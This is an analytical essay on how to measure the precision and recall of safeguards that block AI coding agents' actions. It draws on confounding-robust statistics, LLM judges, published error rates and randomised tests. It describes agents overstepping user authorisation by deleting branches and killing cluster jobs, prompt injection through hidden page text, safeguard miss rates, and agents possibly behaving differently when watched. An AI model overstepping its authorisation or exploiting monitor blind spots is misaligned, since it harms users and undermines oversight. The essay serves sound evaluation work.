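If none of the 400 allowed deletions had done harm, m would be 0, and so would the upper limit Lm, whatever the value of L. Rosenbaum's model gives the same result. The calculation would imply that the 100 blocks prevented nothing, yet a classifier that caught every harmful deletion would leave the same record. The models rule out such a classifier for any finite cap, because its odds of blocking a harmful deletion would be infinite. Allowing for sampling error raises the limit slightly, because a count of 0 in 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. At L = 5, that puts the upper limit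 on precision just under 4% (author's arithmetic).

The size of harm raises the same difficulty. The worst-case bound on the average loss required the analyst to specify a largest possible loss, which is unnecessary with a cap. Suppose that of the 40 harmful allowed deletions, 30 scored 3 on the 0-to-10 severity scale and 10 scored 8. The average for all 400 allowed deletions is 0.425, so at L = 5 the average for the blocked deletions can't exceed five times that, or about 2.1 (author's arithmetic). The limit is low because the method only reweights losses that allowed actions caused. A block gets no credit for preventing a kind of disaster never seen among the allowed actions, which is a serious gap in a method for judging a safeguard meant to stop rare disasters.

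The usual values of the cap can also be much too small when the recorded features are poor. With no features at all, the whole log is one group with m = 0.2%, and L = 5 limits precision to 1%, or five harmful actions among the 500 blocks. The logging-only period described earlier implied a precision of 20% to 60%, which requires an L of about 100 to 300 (author's arithmetic). A cap of 2 or 5 may be reasonable for doctors choosing between similar patients, but for a safeguard it makes sense only after the analyst has recorded most of what the safeguard reacts to. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that even automated systems at technology companies depend on features that nobody logs, so an operator can't assume that the data include all of a classifier's inputs just because a program made the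 decision.

Some statisticians also find a single cap for everyone implausible. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) repeats a remark by Hasegawa and Small that peer pressure may make a few people almost certain to smoke. A cap large enough to cover those few is far too loose for the rest, so the analysis can no longer rule anything out. The paper's *robust marginal sensitivity model* lets the strength of hidden influence vary, and lets the true chance of treatment be exactly 0 or 1 for a non-negligible share of cases. That fits a safeguard better, since a hidden rule can make a block certain. In a simplified calculation, if the cap of 5 held for 90 of the 100 blocked deletions and nothing limited the other ten, the range for precision would widen from 2–50% to 1.8–55% (author's arithmetic). The wider range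 is still informative, but the analyst must justify both the cap and the share of cases it doesn't cover.

### Estimating the range from a log with many features

In a real log, few actions share exactly the same features, so the analyst instead estimates each action's chance of a block from its features, often with logistic regression, and weights each allowed action by its odds of a block. In the deletion group, each allowed deletion then counts as a quarter of a blocked one. The weighted allowed actions stand in for the blocked ones, and their harm rate estimates the precision if no hidden information influenced the blocks.

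Tan's model lets each weight be wrong by a factor of up to L in either direction. To find the highest harm rate that the cap allows, Zhao and colleagues multiply the weights of the worst outcomes by L, divide the others by L and rescale them all to add up to 1. Doing the reverse gives the lowest rate. Tan had already noticed that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, could find both ends of the range, but he did not deal with sampling error. Zhao and colleagues account for it with a *percentile bootstrap*. They resample the data at random, with replacement, about a thousand times and recompute both ends each time. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the lower ends to the 95th percentile of the upper ends. In the deletion group, sampling error in the 40 harmful cases alone would widen the range at L = 5 from 2–50% to about 1.4–65% (author's arithmetic, with a simple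 95% interval for m).

The method does badly when some kinds of cases almost never have a recorded outcome. In simulations with 200 cases, when every kind of case had a fair chance of being observed, the 90% intervals missed the true value about 10% of the time, as they should. When that chance was close to zero for some cases, the intervals missed it between 13.5% and 34% of the time. For a safeguard, this problem would arise with actions it nearly always blocks, because the few it allows must represent all the rest.

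Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, showed that these ranges are too wide even with unlimited data. The deletion group shows why. At L = 5, the highest weights for the 40 harmful deletions add up to 50, and the lowest weights for the 360 harmless ones add up to 18. The total is 68, but the safeguard blocked 100 deletions. Rescaling the weights hides this shortfall and gives an upper limit of 50/68, or 74%. If the weights have to add up to 100, the missing 32 must come from harmless deletions, and the limit falls to 50% (author's arithmetic). The formula given above includes this requirement. Dorn and Guo call such bounds *sharp* because every value inside them is compatible with both the data and the cap.

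Dorn and Guo proved that one balancing condition is enough for each end of the range, even though with many features the weights must balance in the same way for every combination of features. The condition is based on a particular quantile of the outcome given the features. At L = 5, the highest average comes from giving a weight of 5 to the worst sixth of outcomes and a weight of one-fifth to the rest. Their method, *quantile balancing*, estimates that quantile from the data. If the estimate is poor, the range comes out too wide rather than too narrow. The statistical guarantees assume a continuous outcome, such as a loss in dollars, so they don't cover a yes-or-no label for harm. The formulas for the bounds apply to both kinds of outcome, and Dorn and Guo conjecture that the estimation method could be adapted to yes-or-no outcomes.

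Dorn and Guo cite work by Kallus and Zhou, from 2018 onwards, that uses Tan's model to choose decision rules. The analyst judges each candidate rule by its worst result under any hidden influence the cap permits. Suppose one harmful deletion is as bad as four needless blocks. Releasing all 100 blocked deletions is then better than blocking them, even in the worst case, only if L is below 2 (author's arithmetic).

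### Results from fish, wages and Paxlovid

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a question with a well-known answer, whether eating fish raises blood mercury. Using a 2013–2014 US health survey, they compared 234 adults who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish or shellfish in the previous month with 873 who had eaten none or one. After adjusting for eight recorded characteristics and assuming no hidden influence, they estimated that high consumption multiplied blood mercury by about 3.6, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.2. The interval widened to 1.5 to 7.9 at L = 2.72 and to 0.8 to 16 at L = 7.39, where the data no longer established that fish raised mercury (author's conversion from the paper's logarithmic scale). Rosenbaum's model, applied to 234 matched pairs, still showed an increase at G = 7.39, with an interval of 1.5 to 12.6, but that analysis assumes that fish has the same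 effect on everyone.

The mercury finding holds under a fairly large cap because the effect is large. Block precision is harder to pin down because the operator wants to know the level of harm among blocked actions, not just the direction of a difference. At L = 2.72, where the mercury conclusion still holds, the precision of the blocked deletions would lie between 3.7% and 27% (author's arithmetic).

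Sharper bounds can change a conclusion. Dorn and Guo estimated the effect of union membership on the wages of 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. Assuming no hidden influence, they estimated that members earned about 26% more (author's conversion from logarithms). Skill is the obvious hidden factor, because skilled workers may be more likely both to get union jobs and to earn well. At L = 2, the older method's interval included zero, but the gain was still statistically significant with quantile balancing.

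*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) used a similar cap to estimate how many of the COVID-19 patients who would have died without the drug Paxlovid actually received it, as a share. This share corresponds to a safeguard's recall, with treatment playing the role of a block. Records from before the drug was available showed how often similar patients died without it, much as a logging-only period shows how often an agent's actions do harm. Without a cap, the ranges for the share were uninformative, because deaths were rare and doctors prescribed the drug more often than patients died. The study capped the ratio between the chances of treatment for patients who would and would not have died without the drug. The share treated was lower for Black patients than for White patients under any cap up to 1.11, and lower than for Asian patients under any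 cap up to 1.21. For comparison, recorded diabetes changed the chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09.

Few researchers run checks like these. Freidling and Zhao cite surveys in which a sensitivity analysis of any kind appeared in 36 of 135 articles with statistical analysis in major medical journals from January 2012, and in 4 of 64 observational studies in three leading political science journals from 2017. They attribute the low rates partly to methods that cover only simple cases and to results that are hard to explain.

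### How caps multiply over a sequence of decisions

An agent's task consists of many actions, and an operator may want to know how whole sessions would have gone under a looser safeguard. *Offline policy evaluation* estimates the results of a new decision rule from logs produced under the old one. The standard method gives each logged session a weight. For each step, the analyst divides the new rule's probability of making the logged decision by the old rule's probability, then multiplies these ratios together to get the session's weight.

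Hidden information can make each ratio wrong, and the errors multiply. If each ratio can be too low by a factor of 1.5, the weight of a ten-step session can be too low by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A cap that looks strict for one decision therefore barely limits the error over a whole session. Namkoong and colleagues show that when hidden factors can affect every decision, the error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and they conclude that almost any such evaluation is then open to doubt.

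The figure of 58 is an upper limit, and how close a log comes to it depends on how often the safeguard blocks. A cap of 1.5 on the odds of a block changes the weight of an allowed step by nearly 1.5 only if the safeguard almost always blocks such steps. If it blocks 20% of them, the weight changes by a factor of at most 1.1, or 2.6 over ten steps. If it blocks 0.5%, ten steps change the weight by about 2.5% (author's arithmetic). The average harm per session is therefore fairly well determined when the safeguard rarely intervenes. The error can be much larger in sessions with many blocks. The weight of a blocked step depends on the old rule's chance of a block, so a cap of 1.5 can change it by nearly 1.5 if the safeguard rarely blocks such actions, but hardly at all if it nearly always blocks them. For rarely blocked actions, the error can reach a factor of about 3.4 over three blocks in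 a row and about 3,300 over twenty, the two points at which auto mode hands control back to the user (author's arithmetic).

To keep the range usable, Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden information affected only one decision in the sequence. Their example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives at hospital, doctors decide whether to give antibiotics at once, and that decision may reflect unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure. The method assumes that later decisions follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. A cap of 1.5 then applies only once, and the method gives informative ranges in simulations of sepsis care and of treatment for autistic children. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a person approving the initial plan using knowledge that isn't in the log, followed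 by an automated check that uses only logged inputs. In auto mode the classifier rules on each action in turn, so every ruling can depend on hidden information unless the log holds everything the classifier reads.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let hidden factors influence every decision, up to Tan's cap, but assume that past actions do not affect those factors. They call this *memoryless* confounding. A hidden factor may be fixed from the start, like a patient's social circumstances, or arise afresh at each step. Kallus and Zhou argue that without a restriction of this kind the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative", or infinitely so when the sequence has no end. They also assume that the system settles into a stable long-run pattern and that the recorded state determines how good each outcome is.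 Under these assumptions, their bounds on the long-run average result are sharp.

Parts of an agent's log might satisfy the memoryless condition. A repository's initial contents are set before the agent acts, and a brief server failure doesn't depend on what happened earlier. But an agent can also create hidden factors through its own actions. For example, if it opens a web page that contains hostile instructions and the log doesn't record the page's text, those hidden instructions make its later actions more dangerous.

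## Judging blocked actions afterwards, or testing on labelled cases

An analyst who caps the influence of hidden information still has to infer the harm of blocked actions from that of allowed ones. Most developers instead have the actions judged directly. A person or a language model reviews the blocked actions and judges which would have caused harm, or the developers run the safeguard on labelled test actions and report how often it gets them wrong. Both methods give a single figure where the log alone gives a wide range, but the accuracy of that figure depends on the labels.

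### What a reviewer can see

The practice makes sense because many harms are plain from the command and its context. In one of the incidents that Anthropic reported in August 2026, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have stopped hundreds of GPUs' worth of running training jobs. A reviewer can tell without running those commands that they would have done damage. The worst-case bounds ignore that judgement, which almost everyone would accept, and treat such a block as a complete unknown.

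A reviewer also has more time than the classifier and can look at more evidence. The block left the branches on the server, so the reviewer can open the repository and check whether the team had merged them. The reviewer can leave some cases undecided. Suppose a reviewer of the 500 blocked actions in the invented log is sure that 120 would have caused harm and 180 would not, but can't decide about the other 200. If the reviewer is right whenever they feel sure, precision is between 24% and 64%, whatever the truth about the undecided cases (author's arithmetic). That range is about as narrow as the one from the logging-only period.

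The text of a command is often not enough to judge it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, in two workspaces. The command follows instructions in a file called a Makefile, which in one workspace delete only files that the next build will recreate, and in the other delete the source code and the repository's history.

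Wu and colleagues built a test around this problem. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake. An approver that reads only the request and the command sees the same input for both tasks in a pair, so about half of its blocks on this test will be mistakes, however good its judgement (author's arithmetic). Wu and colleagues found that approvers relying on text blocked the dangerous commands and their twins alike. A reviewer who reads only the log has the same limitation. In ordinary work, where few Makefiles contain a trap, nearly all such blocks would be mistakes.

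Their own system, Caper, takes a snapshot before running each command once in a container with the network switched off. It records file changes, reads of credentials and attempted network connections, and passes a summary to a model that either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. Giving the model predicted effects instead of observed ones reduced harm but not mistaken blocks.

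An operator who saves the workspace could replay old blocked commands in the same way and judge them by what they did instead of what they looked like. But the replay covers only what happens inside the container. It would miss the deletion of a branch on a shared server and most of the harm from sending a file to a stranger. The model must also still decide whether the user wanted the effects, since deleting the same files may be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another.

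### Anthropic's published error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had approved. Anthropic collected these from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

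| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes (as deployed) | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". Together with the 0.4% it may sound like a description of a safeguard whose blocks are nearly always right, but to get a precision from the two rates we need the base rate, as with the antibody test:

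precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a million actions include 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier blocks 83% of these, or 830, and 0.4% of the 999,000 harmless actions, or 3,996. So 830 of its 4,826 blocks stopped harmful actions. The table repeats this calculation for two other base rates (author's arithmetic).

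| Base rate of harm | Harmful actions blocked, per million | Harmless actions blocked, per million | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

So the same classifier with the same two error rates could be wrong in 98% or 32% of its blocks. The second pass is still very useful, because at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the fast filter alone would have a precision of about 1% (author's arithmetic).

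Sampling error changes the precision estimate much less than the base rate does. If the 17% stands for 9 misses in 52, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% matches no whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision then ranges from 15% to 18%. Sampling error in the false positive rate matters more, even though that rate was measured on 10,000 calls. A rate of 0.4% means about 40 blocked calls, so its interval runs from about 0.29% to 0.54%, and precision ranges from 13% to 22%. The intervals and precision figures are the author's own calculations.

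The choice of cases probably matters more than their number. An employee caught each of the 52 actions at the time or somebody flagged it later, so the set omits harm that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things as employees, its true recall is below 83%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, which usually makes results look better than they are.

### How did Anthropic label the real traffic?

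Measuring a false positive rate requires deciding which actions were harmless. Anthropic does not explain how it decided this for the 10,000 calls. It may have counted all of them as harmless, because harm is rare, and counted every block as a mistake. The 0.4% would then be the block rate, and some of the roughly 40 blocks may have stopped real harm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the sample would contain about ten harmful calls and the classifier would have blocked about eight of them, for a precision of 21% instead of 17%. The base rate could not be 1 in 100, because a classifier with 83% recall would then have blocked about 83 harmful calls, twice as many as it blocked in total (author's arithmetic).

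Alternatively, somebody may have judged the blocked calls one by one. Anthropic would then have had a direct estimate of precision, which is the number an operator wants, but did not publish it. The reliability of that estimate would depend on the judge.

Whatever the method, an operator can check whether the published rates fit their own log. In the invented log, a false positive rate of 0.4% means that about 399 of the 500 blocks were mistakes, which leaves 101 correct ones and a precision of 20%. If the classifier also caught 83% of harmful actions, there would have been about 122 harmful actions in total, and only 21 would have got through. The log records 199 that got through, so at least one of the two rates must be wrong for this agent and its users. Even if the false positive rate does carry over, its sampling error alone means that precision could be anything from 0 to 42% (author's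 arithmetic). The lower end is 0 because a false positive rate of 0.5% would account for all 500 blocks.

### Precision on deliberately ambiguous requests

Some test sets allow a direct count of right and wrong blocks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target is not. A typical prompt is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", on a cluster that also holds a colleague's jobs with similar names. For each prompt, they wrote a rule listing exactly which targets the user had authorised. They then ran the agent in isolated containers and extracted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode blocked 49 of these, of which 27 were unauthorised and 22 authorised, so its precision was 55% if a block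 counts as correct when the action was unauthorised.

The table gives the counts by type of task. The percentages are the author's arithmetic.

| Task | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | Precision of blocks | Unauthorised share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 | 6 | 71% | 36% |
| Deleting stored files | 6 | 1 | 86% | 95% |
| Deleting branches | 5 | 2 | 71% | 69% |
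| Restarting services | 1 | 13 | 7% | 9% |
| All | 27 | 22 | 55% | 56% |

The figures in the last column explain most of the variation in the column before it. Over the whole benchmark, auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised actions and 19.8% of the authorised ones, so blocking actions at random would have given about the same precision. The blocks were clearly better than chance only for cancelling jobs. The 55% precision is therefore a result of the researchers writing prompts on which the agent would overstep about half the time, and it would be far lower wherever the agent seldom oversteps.

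The sample is also small, at 49 blocks. If they were independent, a 95% interval for the overall precision would run from about 41% to 68% (author's arithmetic). They are not independent, because when auto mode blocked a command to restart a service, the agent often tried again, and each attempt counts as another mistaken block.

Ji and colleagues report that auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81%. They warn against comparing this with Anthropic's 17%, because their benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files in the project directory, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check, but a miss rate measured on the classifier alone leaves out every harmful action that never reaches it.

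### What OpenAI reports for Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable safeguard called Auto-review. Most of the agent's actions run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited permissions, and a separate agent approves or denies requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions, in which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

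They publish no precision for those denials. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. If we treat every request that a user approved as harmless, the false positive rate is 0.9%. Precision would then be about 9% if 1 in 1,000 reviewed requests were harmful and about 50% if 1 in 100 were (author's arithmetic). Reviewed requests are probably riskier than an agent's actions in general, because they require leaving the sandbox, so a higher base rate is plausible for them.

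A user's approval may not show that a request was harmless, though. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of the prompts they see, and paid testers in a study for Anthropic stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Some of the 0.9% may be dangerous requests that a tired user approved and Auto-review rightly refused. If so, the false positive rate is lower than it looks and precision is higher.

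### Correcting for the judge's own mistakes

Suppose that an operator does have a model judge the 500 blocked actions, and that it calls 300 of them, or 60%, harmful. The model will be wrong about some of them. The share it calls harmful depends on its sensitivity (the share of harmful actions it recognises) and its specificity (the share of harmless ones it clears):

judged share = sensitivity × precision + (1 − specificity) × (1 − precision),

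because its "harmful" verdicts consist of harmful actions that it recognised and harmless actions that it got wrong. Solving for precision gives

precision = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect measurement. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which cases to label by hand to make that interval shorter.

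If the judge calls 60% of blocked actions harmful, and its sensitivity and specificity are each known only to lie between 80% and 95%, the formula puts precision between 53% and 73% (author's arithmetic). Precision is lowest when specificity is 80% and sensitivity is 95%. About 267 of the 500 blocked actions are then harmful. The judge correctly labels 253 of them harmful and wrongly labels 47 of the other 233 harmful, which makes 300 in total. Precision is highest when specificity is 95% and sensitivity is 80%, in which case about 367 of the blocked actions are harmful.

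A weak judge makes the corrected estimate much less reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the denominator is 0.8, and an error of five percentage points in the judged share moves the estimate by about six points. If sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 60%, the denominator is 0.3, and the same error moves the estimate by about 17 points (my arithmetic).

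The share of blocks judged harmful sometimes rules out part of the range assumed for the judge's accuracy. If the judge called only 10% of the blocks harmful, its specificity could not be below 90%, because a lower specificity would mean it called more than 10% of the harmless actions harmful. Precision would be between 0 and 6.7% (author's arithmetic).

### Assuming that the judge is equally good on blocked actions

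To measure a judge's accuracy, such as the 80% and 95% used here, we need cases whose true outcome we know, and the log has those only for allowed actions. Rambachan and colleagues formalise a method that lenders and hospitals already use, which relies on a *proxy outcome*, something recorded for every case that tends to agree with the missing outcome. For a refused mortgage, the proxy might be whether the applicant defaulted on a credit card. The method assumes that among cases with the same recorded features, the proxy agrees with the truth equally often whether or not the true outcome is known. For a safeguard, the proxy is the judge's verdict, so the method assumes that among actions with the same recorded features, the judge is right as often on blocked actions as on allowed ones.

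If a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time and calls 300 of the 500 blocks harmful, it is wrong about 50 of them. The number of blocks that stopped harm is 250 if all 50 mistakes were harmless actions it called harmful, and 350 if all 50 were harmful actions it called harmless. Precision is therefore between 50% and 70% (author's arithmetic). The formula in Rambachan and colleagues' main text covers only cases in which the agreement rate and the share judged harmful add up to no more than 1. Here they add up to 1.5, but counting the mistakes gives the bounds directly.

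The assumption is hard to believe for a safeguard, because agreement on allowed actions almost entirely measures how the judge treats harmless ones. In the invented log, 99.8% of allowed actions did no harm, so a judge that called everything harmless would be right about 99.8% of them.

A less extreme judge can distort the estimate nearly as much. Suppose it recognises half of all harmful actions and labels 1 in 1,000 harmless ones harmful. Among the 99,500 allowed actions, it misses about 100 of the 199 harmful ones and mislabels about 99 harmless ones. That is about 199 errors, so its agreement is again 99.8%. Suppose also that 250 of the 500 blocks stopped harm. The judge recognises 125 of them and so calls 25% of the blocks harmful. Under the proxy assumption, it makes at most one mistake on the 500 blocks, so precision must lie between 24.8% and 25.2%. This narrow range excludes the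 true value, which is 50% (author's arithmetic).

The operator can do better by measuring sensitivity and specificity separately on the allowed actions and then applying the Rogan–Gladen formula. With 199 harmful allowed actions, the operator would estimate this judge's sensitivity at between about 43% and 57%, and precision at between about 44% and 58% (author's arithmetic). The precision range includes the true value. This procedure still assumes that each error rate is the same for blocked and allowed actions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a similar condition, called judge invariance, for applying a judge's measured error rates to a different model's answers.

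Invariance is doubtful here for two reasons. The safeguard failed to recognise the harmful actions it allowed, so they are probably hard for another judge to recognise too. The harmless actions it blocked looked dangerous, so another judge will probably call a larger share of them harmful than it would of ordinary harmless actions. If so, estimates from the allowed actions understate the judge's sensitivity on the blocked actions and overstate its specificity, and both errors raise the corrected precision.

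Large errors of this kind can be detected when the formula gives an impossible precision. If the judge just described, with its sensitivity of 50% on allowed actions, classified 56% of the blocks as harmful, the formula would return a precision of 112% (author's arithmetic). The operator would then know that the error rates measured on allowed actions did not apply to blocked ones. Smaller errors would give a believable precision, so the operator could miss them.

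### Judges that share the safeguard's blind spots

In the worst case, the judge is a copy of the safeguard. It labels all 500 blocked actions harmful and all allowed actions harmless, and it is correct on 99.8% of the allowed ones. The proxy assumption then gives a precision of 99.8% (author's arithmetic), whatever the blocked actions would have done. A language model that reads the same stripped transcript under a similar policy may give nearly the same labels as the safeguard.

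The remedy is to give the judge information that the safeguard lacked. In AmPermBench the judge was Claude Opus, from the same developer as the classifier, but Ji and colleagues gave it the full conversation and the list of authorised targets. A human annotator checked 50 actions against the same list and agreed with the judge on 44. If that sample resembled the full set, only about ten of the 50 were blocked actions (author's arithmetic), so the 88% agreement is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on blocked actions.

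More context does not always help. When Anthropic showed the classifier the agent's commentary and tool outputs, the classifier performed worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced its verdict. Facts about the environment seem safer to add. By August 2026, the classifier received the repository's state before commands that could discard uncommitted work, and it checked whether an upload's destination was public or private. A judge who reviews blocks later could use the same facts, along with anything learned since.

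Human labels can have the same weakness. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) had people label 324 actions by agents that operate a desktop computer, using the same information that the safeguard would see. This makes the comparison fair, but the annotators, like the safeguard, would miss a danger that wasn't visible on the screen. The best of the four safeguards, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the human labels on 79.9% of all actions. On 58 actions from tasks where the researchers had altered the environment to create a hazard, it matched 50%, while a safeguard that allowed everything would have matched 53% (author's arithmetic).

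The same researchers also ran 45 altered tasks from start to finish and then checked the state of the computer, such as whether a file still had its original contents. The agent finished its task but broke a safety condition in 37.8% of runs without a safeguard and 33.3% with the best one. The safeguard averted harm in two runs, in one of them by stopping the task altogether. In a third run, it halted a task that the agent had completed safely without it. With so few changed outcomes, chance variation between runs could explain the difference. A score of 79.9% against human labels would have suggested a larger effect.

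### Labels for authorisation

Many published labels record whether the user authorised an action, which affects any precision calculated from them. AmPermBench's rules list what the user permitted. If the agent cancels a colleague's job that had crashed the day before, the benchmark counts the action as unsafe even though nobody lost anything. Anthropic's 52 cases are similar, since a case could be included because an employee had refused the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

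Suppose reviewers find that 450 of the 500 blocks stopped something unauthorised. The operator can report 90% precision for authorisation, but needs a further assumption to say anything about harm. If authorised actions never do harm, at most 450 of the blocks prevented harm, so precision for harm is between 0 and 90% (author's arithmetic). That assumption can fail, as with the mistaken order to delete a database table, and the authorisation labels cannot raise the lower limit above zero.

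Labelling for harm requires a threshold for how much harm counts. When Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions for severity, it reported its comparison of auto mode with manual approval at a score of 7 or more, and it also found a gap between the two at all the other levels it tested. An operator who grades blocked actions the same way will get a different precision for each threshold. Precision will be highest if losing a scratch file counts as harm and lowest if only damage to production systems does.

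Recall depends on the threshold too. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which hostile text tries to take over the agent, when the attacks involved running code remotely, stealing secrets or uploading data. It denied 90.2% across all attack types, including destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases got through because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review. If OpenAI relabelled those cases as harmless, recall would rise without any change to the safeguard.

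## Randomised tests of a safeguard

The methods described so far rely on either assumptions about the missing outcomes or somebody's judgement of them. An operator can also observe some of these outcomes by randomising when the safeguard may act. An operator who instead chose which tasks to run unguarded would probably choose the safe ones. Comparisons from ordinary use have a similar weakness. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But nobody assigned the modes at random, so the two groups may have involved different kinds of work.

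### Running tasks with the safeguard on and off

Suppose the 100,000 actions in the invented log came from 2,000 tasks, and the operator also ran 2,000 tasks with the safeguard off, assigning tasks to the two groups at random. The log's 199 harmful actions occurred in 180 tasks, while 250 of the tasks run without the safeguard ended in harm. The harm rate is 12.5% with the safeguard off (p0) and 9% with it on (p1). The difference of 3.5 percentage points estimates the net harm prevented, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 5.4 points. The author calculated all results for this example.

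That estimate did not require anyone to label blocks. It also includes harm done by a block itself and harm from a reworded command that gets through, both of which the earlier definitions leave out.

The experiment doesn't show how many tasks the safeguard saved, meaning tasks that would have ended in harm with it off but not with it on. It may have made other tasks worse, and the 3.5 points are the tasks saved minus the tasks made worse. The figures fit 70 saved tasks out of 2,000 with none made worse, and they also fit 250 saved and 180 made worse. In general,

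max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share saved ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

The share of saved tasks can't exceed p0 because a saved task must be harmful without the safeguard, and it can't exceed 1 − p1 because the task must be harmless with it. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that such limits are the tightest the data allow. His example is a website test in which half of users click whether they see the old page or the new one. The new page may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have led half of the users to click when they otherwise wouldn't and stopped the other half from clicking. Analysts can usually narrow the range by using recorded features to group similar cases, applying the limits to each group, and averaging the results. The range shrinks to a single value only if, within every group, the outcome under one of the two versions never varies.

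The safeguard's log can narrow the range further if we assume that the safeguard changes nothing until it blocks something. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 guarded tasks contained a block, and 30 of those 400 still ended in harm. Another 150 guarded tasks ended in harm with no block, and under this assumption they would have done so without the safeguard too. The unguarded group had 250 harmful tasks, so about 100 of the 400 tasks with a block would have ended in harm without the safeguard. That is a precision of 25% (95% interval about 16% to 34%), and the share saved falls between 3.5% and 5%. This precision is for tasks, not single blocks, because a task could contain a needless block and an unrelated harmful action. The assumption fails if agents behave differently when they detect that something is checking them.

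### Two safeguards tested this way in 2026

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested AttriGuard, a safeguard against hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still propose the same action if that material had less influence over it. For each of three kinds of outside text, they ran 14 tasks five times with the safeguard on and five times with it off. When the text conflicted with the user's instructions, a particular unauthorised effect occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard (p0) and 2 of 70 with it (p1). The share of runs saved is therefore between 21% and 24% (author's arithmetic). The width of this range equals p1 whenever p0 and p1 add up to less than 100%, so the range is narrow here because few unauthorised effects remained with AttriGuard on.

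Sampling error matters much more in this study than the width of that range. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 4.3 to 42.9 points, because there were only 14 tasks and the five runs of each task resemble one another. Treating the 70 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 11 to 32 points (author's arithmetic).

The same runs show effects that labelling the blocks would have missed. Under conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorised action and nine for the authorised one, so its precision in blocking unauthorised actions was 59% (author's arithmetic). The agent went on to do what the user had asked after 12 of the 13 correct blocks, but after none of the nine mistaken ones. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that the safeguard would prevent more of the outcomes users wanted under conflicting text than under text that agreed with them.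 The result went the other way, with users getting the authorised outcome in 54.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 67.1% with it, although that gap could be chance.

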